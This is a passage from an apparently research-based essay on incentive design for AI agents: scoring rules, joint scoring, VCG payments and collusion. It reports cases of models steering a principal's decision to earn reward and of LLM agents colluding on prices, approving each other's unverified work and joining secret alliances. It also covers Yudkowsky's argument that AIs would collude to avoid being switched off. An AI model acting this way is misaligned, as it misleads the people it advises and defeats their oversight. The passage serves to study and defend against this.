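The probabilities cancel, so the agent can't lower its loss by changing which action is more likely. If it reports 0.05 for A, its expected loss rises to 0.63, because she now tests A rarely but multiplies the penalty by 20 when she does. Chen and colleagues compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked.

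In the example, randomising lowers the principal's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.575. She can reduce this loss by trying the worse action less often, but an action she tries once in a thousand decisions needs a multiplier of 1,000. She would occasionally have to carry out even a proposal that would destroy the factory. Chen and colleagues prove that she can't avoid this if she wants strict incentives for honest forecasts about every action in a decision market. When an action has no chance of being taken, an agent's payment can't depend on whether its forecast for that action was right.

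The human can set each action's probability of being chosen after reading the forecasts, as long as the agents believe that every action has a chance of being chosen. But they may doubt this, because once she has read the forecasts, she would rather take the best action than randomize.

### Paying for results as well as accuracy

With a single agent, the principal can fix the example more simply by paying the agent 1 if the action succeeds and subtracting its Brier loss whether or not it succeeds. If the action's chance of success is *q*, an honest agent expects *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. The agent therefore expects more if she takes A, and it still does best by forecasting A's chances accurately. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the payment favors success over failure.

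*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every proper rule for eliciting both a recommendation and a forecast works by giving or selling the agent shares in the principal's project, which pay in proportion to the utility she ends up with. In the example, an agent that forecasts *p* in effect buys 2*p* shares for a total price of *p*², and each share pays 1 if the action succeeds. Each share costs more than the last, so the agent stops buying when the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, and the number it buys therefore reveals its forecast.

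This method can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and how much utility to expect from it. Suppose the principal pays for an accurate forecast of all ten possible outcomes, using a form of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the best action makes the outcomes equally likely, an honest forecast scores 0.1. An honest forecast for a bad action with a certain result scores 1, so the agent recommends the bad action.

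Oesterheld and Conitzer find that, when there are several agents, in general none of them may hold a position that gains value when the project does badly, because that agent would then have a reason to give bad advice. The human also can't simply pay agents according to how much their evidence changes her mind, as a prediction market does. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each agent's number of shares by how useful she expects its information to be before she hears it. Paying for the work of finding information is a separate problem. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, they look for the payments that minimise her worst-case regret, compared with the first-best, when she never learns what that work cost the agents.

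Hudson objects that paying for realised utility requires the principal to specify her utility function, which is hard for complicated outcomes. That seems slightly too strong, because she only has to judge one outcome, after it has occurred. But Hudson also points out that an outcome might change what she wants or whether she can report it honestly. If the payment depends on how satisfied she says she is, the agent gains from any plan that makes her say she is satisfied. This is a version of the problem of apparent and real quality.

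### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own remedy needs at least two agents but no measure of the principal's utility. Each agent's score is the average loss of the other agents minus its own loss, so the scores always add up to zero. With two agents and the Brier score, if she takes action *a*, agent 1 expects

(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two forecasts for *a*, and *q* is its true chance of success. The term *q*(1 − *q*), which made B attractive, has cancelled because both agents face the same uncertainty. If agent 2 is honest about both actions, agent 1 can never get more than 0, and it gets 0 by being honest, whichever action she takes.

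Hudson shows that every equilibrium leads to the best action by assuming that the principal believes the highest forecast she receives for each action. An agent can expect a score of at least 0 by being honest, whatever the others do. Since the scores add up to zero, every agent's expected score in equilibrium must be exactly 0.

Now suppose some forecast is higher than A's true 0.6. She then takes an action that at least one agent has overrated. Another agent could forecast that action honestly and earn more than 0. Its forecast wouldn't change her choice, because she believes the higher number. This can't happen in equilibrium, so no forecast exceeds 0.6. If some agent forecasts less than 0.6 for A, another agent could report 0.6. She would then take A, and the honest agent would again earn more than 0. So in equilibrium she takes A, and every agent forecasts it correctly.

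The outcome depends on how the human combines the forecasts. Suppose she believed the lowest forecast for each action and broke ties in favour of B. If both agents reported 0 for A and 0.1 for B, neither could get her to take A by changing only its own forecasts, so this would be an equilibrium, and she would take B. If she believed the highest forecast and agents made honest mistakes, she would tend to pick actions that an agent had overrated. Averaging the forecasts works with two agents if she maximises expected utility, but with three or more, one agent may be unable to get a good action chosen when the others have underrated it. Following an agent picked at random works with any number of agents.

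Hudson also proves that scoring rules treating all outcomes and agents alike can give this result only if they are zero-sum, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

The agents still have little reason to be accurate about actions the human doesn't take. She can get honest forecasts for some of those by randomising, but only among actions she would be willing to try if she knew their true results, so she never has to risk a disaster. She must also describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but not what to order. An agent can predict that he won't enjoy the meal, which leads him to order something cheap and makes the prediction come true. Adding detail creates more actions to compare, but he could find the best of 1,024 in ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting them into two groups.

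The proof's most important assumption is that all the agents know the same true probabilities. Suppose agent 1 knows them, but agent 2's best estimates are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. If both are honest, the principal takes A, and agent 1 earns 0.2² = 0.04. If agent 1 instead reports 0.05 for A, she takes B because of agent 2's forecast of 0.5, and agent 1 earns 0.4² = 0.16. Agent 1 therefore gains by steering her towards the action its rival has misjudged most, as the energy expert did. Agent 2 might learn to expect this, but it is no longer an equilibrium for both to be honest. Hudson leaves agents with different information to future work, although this is the usual case when a principal consults several agents to learn more than any one of them knows.

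### When agents care which action she takes

So far, the agents have cared only about their scores, but an agent may also care which plan is chosen. In the energy example, agent A gets 3 more from the software than from the insulation, while the manager gets 10 from the insulation and 6 from the software. If she pays A a share *c* of her realised value, A proposes the insulation only if 4*c* is more than 3. She would then have to pay A over three quarters of the 10 and keep less than 2.5, whereas the software would give her 6 without any payment. It is cheaper to pay only for a plan worth 10, as in the first section, but then she has to know how good a plan A could offer.

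In general, an agent that gains *h* from steering the human to its preferred action will do so only if she loses less than *h*/*c* as a result. A small share *c* is enough to deter manipulation that would cause her large losses, but the agent can still benefit from some manipulation that causes her small ones.

Joint scoring can also outweigh an agent's interest if the scores are large enough. Suppose the principal multiplies all scores by *k*, and agent 1 gains *h* if she takes B. If agent 2 is honest, agent 1 has to forecast slightly more than 0.6 for B to get her to take it. This lowers agent 1's score by 0.5² × *k*, so it is honest if *k* is greater than 4*h*. However, agent 2 isn't scored on A when she takes B, so it loses nothing by underrating A. In one equilibrium, both agents forecast 0.35 for A and agent 1 forecasts slightly more than that for B. To rule this out, *k* has to be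 greater than 8*h*.

Another approach is to cancel the agent's interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast probability of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose her cutoff is one half, and the forecaster gains 0.2 if she rents the hall. If the true probability *p* is below the cutoff, raising the forecast to one half reduces the forecaster's expected reward under the Brier score by (0.5 − *p*)². That is less than 0.2 whenever *p* is above about 0.05, so the forecaster will get her to rent the hall unless rain is very unlikely.

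The mayor can restore honesty by paying the forecaster an extra 0.2 whenever she chooses the park. She needs only a rough estimate of the forecaster's interest. If her estimate is off by 0.01, the forecaster misleads her only when the true probability is within 0.1 of the cutoff. Boutilier proves more general limits of this kind. The model also assumes that her decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, which is true of rain but not of the results of most plans.

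### Charging agents for their effect on others

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments take the agents' interests into account instead of cancelling them. Every agent reports how much it values each action, and the principal takes the action with the highest total value, including her own. Each agent then pays the highest total value the others could have got without it, minus the total value they get with it. If the others are better off with the agent, it receives money.

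In the energy example, suppose the manager can verify what a plan is worth to her once she sees it. Without agent A and its plans, the best option is the tariff, worth 5 to her and 2 to B, or 7 in total. If A reveals the insulation, she takes it because its total value is 11. The others get 10, which is 3 more than without A, so A is paid 3 and ends up with 4, including the 1 it gets from the plan. If A hides the insulation, she takes the software. The others then get 6, which is 1 less than without A, so A pays 1 and ends up with 3. A therefore does better by revealing the insulation. Exaggerating doesn't help A either. If it reveals both plans but claims that the software is worth 6 to it, she takes the software and A again ends up with 3.

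The method works because each agent's payoff equals the total value for everyone minus an amount that the agent can't influence, so each agent wants the total to be as high as possible. The manager may not want that. She gets 7 whether or not A reveals the insulation, since A collects the whole benefit of its better plan. And if the software really were worth 6 to A, the rule would choose it over the insulation, although the insulation is better for her. A person who sees no reason to satisfy an AI agent's preferences would not want the rule to make that choice.

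She must also know what each plan is worth to her. If she relies only on A's estimate, A can exaggerate the benefits of the software. She could instead base the payments on the value she actually gets, but A would then bear all the risk of a bad result, as if it owned her whole project.

### What a payment means for a trained model

A human forecaster can spend a payment, whereas a language model's reward in training is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters, making behaviour that scored well more likely. This partly answers Kolt's doubt that AI agents have the self-interest that payments rely on, because the equilibria above can be read as predictions about which behaviour training will favour, whether or not the model is self-interested. After training ends, further scores have no effect unless someone trains the model on them or the model has learned to pursue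 high scores.

Whether a model gains by steering the decision then depends on what training rewards. If developers score forecasts only against records of past decisions, a model gains nothing by understating A, because its forecast can't change which action was taken. If the forecasts determine the actions during training, the model can be rewarded for steering. Hudson describes ways steering could arise even if training doesn't directly reward it. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models with the best records, some of which got them by steering. A model trained on past data might also start steering once it is in use and recognises that its forecasts affect events.

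Hudson tested joint scoring on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that deliberately rewarded steering. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the action taken became more accurate, but forecasts across all actions improved at first and then got worse. The simulated principal's utility levelled off early. With joint scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising. In a second test, on models that had already learned to steer, scoring two different forecasts from the same model against each other removed this behaviour faster and more fully than just removing the reward for it.

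The two forecasts differed because parts of the network were randomly switched off. The experiment shows that joint scoring can work despite some disagreement, but it is a weak test of what happens when one agent knows something the other doesn't.

Randomising is also harder in training than in theory. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) trains simulated agents with scores divided by the action's probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the model gets no feedback on the action from most batches of data, and occasionally gets a score multiplied by 1,000. Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

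The size of a reward also has a different meaning in training. Multiplying every reward by ten may change little, because accuracy keeps the same weight relative to everything else the training rewards. If a developer also gives the model 0.2 whenever a user accepts its proposal, this has the same effect as the forecaster's interest in the banquet hall. The mayor couldn't count on knowing the size of that interest, but the developer knows the exact figure and can remove or offset it. However, a model may also have picked up preferences from earlier training that nobody has measured. In that case, nobody can calculate how large the accuracy reward must be, and a model that forecasts honestly in training might still act on those preferences when it isn't being scored.

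## Can the agents defeat the choice rule by colluding?

The results on competition in earlier sections depend on each agent deciding separately what to propose. If the agents coordinate, they may withhold better offers that would have forced rivals to improve theirs, and an agent that knows a plan's faults may not disclose them.

### Agreements that a Nash equilibrium allows

The definition of Nash equilibrium covers only changes by one agent at a time, so it doesn't rule out gains from changing together.

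In an example from the section on delegated choice, the principal takes the better of two offers and tosses a coin if they are equally good. Each agent has a good plan, worth 6 to the principal and 1 to the agent, and a bad plan, worth 2 to the principal and 3 to the agent. The table gives the agents' average payoffs, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 offers its good plan | Agent 2 offers its bad plan |
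|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 offers its good plan | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Agent 1 offers its bad plan | 0, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The agents are in a Nash equilibrium when both offer their good plans, because an agent that switched plans alone would lose and get nothing. If both switch, though, each gets 1.5 and the principal gets 2 instead of 6.

In a strong equilibrium, a stricter concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Offering the good plans fails this test. But *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) points out that the test is too strict, because it also counts agreements that the players would break. Suppose the good plan is worth 2 to its agent instead of 1. The agents then get 1 each if both offer good plans and 1.5 each if both offer bad ones. But if one agent broke an agreement to offer bad plans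 and offered its good one, it would get 2. If the agents can talk but can't bind themselves, neither can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed coalition-proof equilibrium for players in this position. Such an equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing joint changes, meaning those that no smaller group within the coalition could profitably break in a self-enforcing way. When the good plan is worth 1 to its agent, offering good plans is not coalition-proof, because neither agent would want to go back on a joint switch to bad ones. When it is worth 2, offering good plans is coalition-proof but still not a strong equilibrium.

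A principal designing a choice rule can use a result of Moreno and Wooders. The principal repeatedly removes every strategy that is worse for a player than some alternative, whatever the others do. If only one outcome remains, it is coalition-proof. When the good plan is worth 2, an agent always does better by offering it, so only the good plans remain.

Agents can also benefit from randomising together. Suppose two agents each alter one of two accounts, and the principal has time to check only one. The fraud succeeds if both agents alter the same account and she checks the other. Each agent gets 1 and she gets −2 if it succeeds, and each agent gets −1 and she gets 2 if it fails. If all three choose an account independently at random, the fraud succeeds a quarter of the time and each agent averages −0.5. If the agents use a secret coin toss to pick the same account, it succeeds half the time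 and they average 0. She can't prevent this by changing how she chooses which account to check, and neither agent gains by ignoring the coin. Moreno and Wooders analyse a three-player matching pennies game with these payoffs to show why a theory of collusion has to allow for shared random signals.

### When repeated collusion can last

Agents that meet repeatedly can punish one another for breaking an agreement. Suppose that *n* agents gain *V* per round by colluding and share it equally. An agent that breaks the agreement takes all of *V* once, and the others then stop cooperating, so it earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, colluding forever is worth *V*/*n* + γ*V*/*n* + γ²*V*/*n* and so on, which adds up to *V*/(*n*(1 − γ)). Breaking the agreement is worth *V*. Collusion can therefore last if

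*V*/(*n*(1 − γ)) ≥ *V*, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The discount factor γ must be at least 0.5 for two agents and 0.9 for ten. *V* cancels out, so the size of the gain doesn't affect these thresholds in this model. If agents care equally about every round but each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, γ is 0.9, which is just enough for ten agents.

More generally, an agent may still earn something after the agreement breaks down. If the good plan is worth 2 to its agent, a colluding agent gets 1.5 per round, while one that breaks the agreement gets 2 once and 1 per round afterwards. It keeps the agreement if γ is at least (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 0.5. With ten such agents, the threshold is 0.94. Even above the threshold, collusion is only one possible equilibrium, and competing in every round is another.

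Collusion is harder to sustain if the agents are slow to notice a breach. Suppose an agent keeps taking *V* until the others notice, which happens with probability *d* in each round. The condition becomes

γ ≥ (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + *d*).

With *d* = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.83 for two agents and from 0.9 to 0.98 for ten. This is one reason for keeping proposals secret. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that competition authorities often recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then undercut the others without their noticing at once. However, if the agents can see which plan the principal adopts, then with only two agents the loser knows who beat it. The principal would also have to hide or delay news of her decision.

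If the agents meet only once, they can't later punish each other for breaking the agreement. Threats of punishment also fail if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round and, by backward induction, in any earlier one. This protects the principal only if a single round has no collusive equilibrium. When the good plan is worth 1 to its agent, the agents can both offer bad plans even if they never meet again.

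If the shares are unequal, the agent with the smallest is the most likely to cheat. An agent that gets a fraction *s* of *V* stays in the agreement only if its γ is at least 1 − *s*, so in an 80–20 split the agent with 20 per cent needs a γ of at least 0.8. But agents that differ in patience can give the less patient one a larger share. An agent with a γ of 0.5 needs half the gain and one with a γ of 0.9 needs a tenth, so they can divide the remaining 40 per cent in any way.

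Agents may also need a way to pay each other. In the drug example from the section on market alignment, the two advisers' total payoff is highest when both are honest, so they can't both gain by misleading the doctor. If adviser B's bias were 1.8 instead of 0.6, market alignment would still hold, with weights of three quarters and one quarter, but the advisers could raise their total from 2 to 2.2 by always recommending drug B. Adviser B would then get 2.3 and adviser A −0.1, so A would agree only if B could pay it at least 1.1.

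### The dispute over superintelligent agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, thinks that AI safety researchers have neglected designs with many AI systems because they assume that superintelligent systems would always collude. He needs only to describe some arrangements in which they would not collude to refute that assumption.

Drexler proposes using many systems and arranging their work so that any one of them can spoil a deception. The systems have different training and opposed tasks, such as proposing plans and finding fault with them, and they communicate only through narrow channels. Each answers a bounded question without memory of earlier ones and with too little information about its circumstances to plan a conspiracy. Drexler points out that designers already have practical reasons to build systems this way, since varied proposers and critics give better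 answers. Overseers could also save a system's state and rerun it under many different conditions, which would make deception risky. In terms of the repeated game, Drexler would make *n* large and the other agents' chance of noticing a breach small, and would remove each system's stake in later rounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, replies that if twenty systems much smarter than us can all do better by cooperating, we should not expect to stop them. They may find a method that their designers never considered. They don't need similar aims, because two systems that want different things may still both prefer an even chance of controlling the world to the certainty of being switched off. They also don't need to interact repeatedly if each can predict how the others reason and cooperate only with those that would cooperate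 in return. Humans would be left out of the agreement because they can't predict the systems this well.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they could protect the world from stronger systems built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that systems with bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences, and that people could use them to prepare before the stronger ones arrive. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that AIs helping humans to build an aligned superintelligence would lose all hope of getting what they want once it was built, so they would look especially hard for ways to collude as the work neared completion.

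Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether the agents would gain anything by colluding. Two agents have no reason to collude if one's gain is always the other's loss. Debate gives the agents scores that add up to zero, but they may still share an interest if they also care about something other than their scores. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could use current training methods to give two agents exactly opposed aims.

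They also disagree about how well the systems could predict one another. Suppose the good plan is worth 2 to its agent, and each agent expects the other to make the same choice with probability *r*. Offering the bad plan gives an agent 1.5*r* on average, and offering the good plan gives it *r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 − *r*. It therefore prefers the bad plan if *r* is above 0.8, even if the two agents never meet again. Nash equilibrium excludes this reasoning because it treats the other agent's choice as fixed. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, but a trained system might follow it anyway.

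Copies of one model have the best chance of reaching such a high *r*, and they tend to make the same errors even without intending to collude. Drexler accepts that a designer should often treat several copies as a single source of information, and he relies on systems that differ. In his view, each additional independent system could expose a plot. If Yudkowsky is right about prediction, the number of systems matters much less, because every system can predict that the others will cooperate.

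On an intermediate view, designers could probably prevent collusion in a large, carefully arranged group of agents, but two unrestricted agents, as in a debate, would almost certainly collude once they became capable enough. This fits the repeated game, where the threshold for collusion is lowest with two agents.

Neither argument is conclusive. Yudkowsky's relies on agents predicting each other to a degree that nobody has demonstrated. Drexler's shows that safer arrangements may exist, but not that developers will use them. Many deployed agents keep memories, use the internet and run as copies of a few models, which is far from the design Drexler describes.

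### Evidence from pricing agents

Most experiments on collusion among learning agents are about pricing. A high price benefits the sellers at the buyer's expense, much as a bad plan benefits the agents at the principal's expense.

In the best-known early result, published in 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple programs in a simulated market learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, explains that these programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as the theory of repeated games requires. Fish and colleagues later put agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market, and the agents also quickly reached high prices, though small changes in the prompt affected how high.

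High prices alone don't show that anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two markets. They trained small language models against different rivals and then paired each model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a rival that always copied their last price kept prices high but didn't react when the other seller cut its price, so the cut was profitable. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match price cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. Some pairs of the first kind earned almost the same profits as some pairs of the second, so an observer couldn't have told from profits alone which pairs would punish a price cut.

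Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices, without training them for the task. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. If colluding agents don't punish defectors, a principal could break up the collusion by adding one agent that makes better offers. If they do, the new agent may learn to collude with them.

Lee tested whether sellers collude less when they run different models, using the cheapest models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four ran the same model, Claude and Gemini sellers captured 79 and 72 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, and DeepSeek sellers captured 24 per cent. GPT sellers gained nothing, because they charged more than a monopoly would and lost customers. In markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers, the figure was 92 per cent. With one seller of each kind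 it was only 2 per cent, compared with an average of 40 per cent for the unmixed markets, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Mixing models may therefore reduce collusion, but using models from two companies doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Agents that check each other's work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the case of a principal who asks agents to review each other. Two agents each checked a piece of code, then approved or rejected the other's work. A rule allowed an agent to approve only if it had seen the other's complete record, but the channel between them was too small to send it. The agents still had a reason to approve, because they earned points for correct verdicts and the work was usually sound.

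Cahyono let 15 pairs of each model develop this habit, saved their histories, and continued each history from the same point under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents approved unverified work.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
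| Rewards stop and one agent is replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the repeated game, collusion should end when the agents can no longer gain from it. They mostly kept colluding, which suggests that they were following a habit stored in their memories. Replacing one agent stopped joint approval only while there were no rewards. When rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. The result supports Drexler's preference for systems that don't remember earlier tasks.

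This result is weaker evidence of a conspiracy because the agents couldn't both follow the rule and approve sound work. When Cahyono removed the limit on the channel and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding approved only 2 of 135 faulty items.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, invited twelve models playing games to join a secret alliance that the invitation described as unfair to the other players. Ten accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused this invitation but often accepted a neutrally worded one. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret strategy hint, but only 3 per cent of its alliances formed because it usually chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative group a private channel without suggesting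 that they collude. With about 58 per cent of the models, the pair then gained some advantage over the rest of the group, though the test counted any advantage above zero.

### Rewards for reporting and contracts that resist collusion

The principal can try to make exposing collusion more profitable for an agent than taking part in it. Competition authorities do this by offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite the case of MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel of European truck makers to which it belonged.

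They also describe Banerjee's proposal for pricing agents, in which a regulator guarantees the revenue of the first agent to cut its price but pays only if the others retaliate. In the example with plans worth 2 to the agents, the guarantee would have to raise the defector's later payoff from 1 to at least 1.5 per round. The defector would then lose nothing by breaking the agreement, so collusion would fail however patient the agents were. If the guarantee works, no agent colludes and the regulator never has to pay.

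Jean Tirole studied a related problem in 1986. In his model, a principal employs a supervisor to report on an agent, but the agent can bribe the supervisor to stay silent. The principal can prevent this by rewarding a report with more than the largest bribe the agent would pay. In the energy example, agent A gains 3 by hiding its insulation plan. If B knows about the plan, the factory manager has to offer B slightly more than 3 to reveal it. If A can pass on only half of what it spends on a bribe, because secret payments are risky or wasteful, slightly more than 1.5 is enough. Without such losses, if three agents know about the plan and she rewards the first to report it, A has to bribe all three, so she only has to offer slightly more than 1. If she also fines A a small amount for hiding a plan, A does better by proposing the insulation, and she pays no reward.

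Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later studied collusion between agents that also keep secrets from each other. To agree on a bribe, each agent has to reveal something about what the deal is worth to it, but each has a reason to lie. Negotiations may therefore fail, and a principal can design a contract to exploit this. AI agents that could read each other's reasoning or prove their aims to each other would not face this obstacle.

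Rewards for reporting also encourage false accusations. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a system in which an agent submits evidence with a deposit and loses the deposit if the report is judged false. If the reward is 10 and a false report has a 20 per cent chance of passing the check, any deposit above 2.5 makes false reports unprofitable on average. With a deposit just above that, a true report with a 60 per cent chance of passing still earns about 5 on average. The system keeps the informer anonymous to prevent retaliation, but anonymity can't help much if only two agents took part, because the other one will know who the informer is.

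Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. They also point out that an agent may follow a collusive pattern without representing it as collusion, and so have nothing to report. The agents in Cahyono's experiment often described their approvals as reasonable, so a reward for reporting might have had little effect on them.

Simply telling agents not to collude seems unreliable. According to Lee, an enforced rule reduced collusion between language-model sellers in the experiments in *Institutional AI* (2026), but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

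All these rewards and penalties depend on the principal keeping control of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to children who rule a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a chest of treasure. The payments work only until the sociopaths can take the chest.
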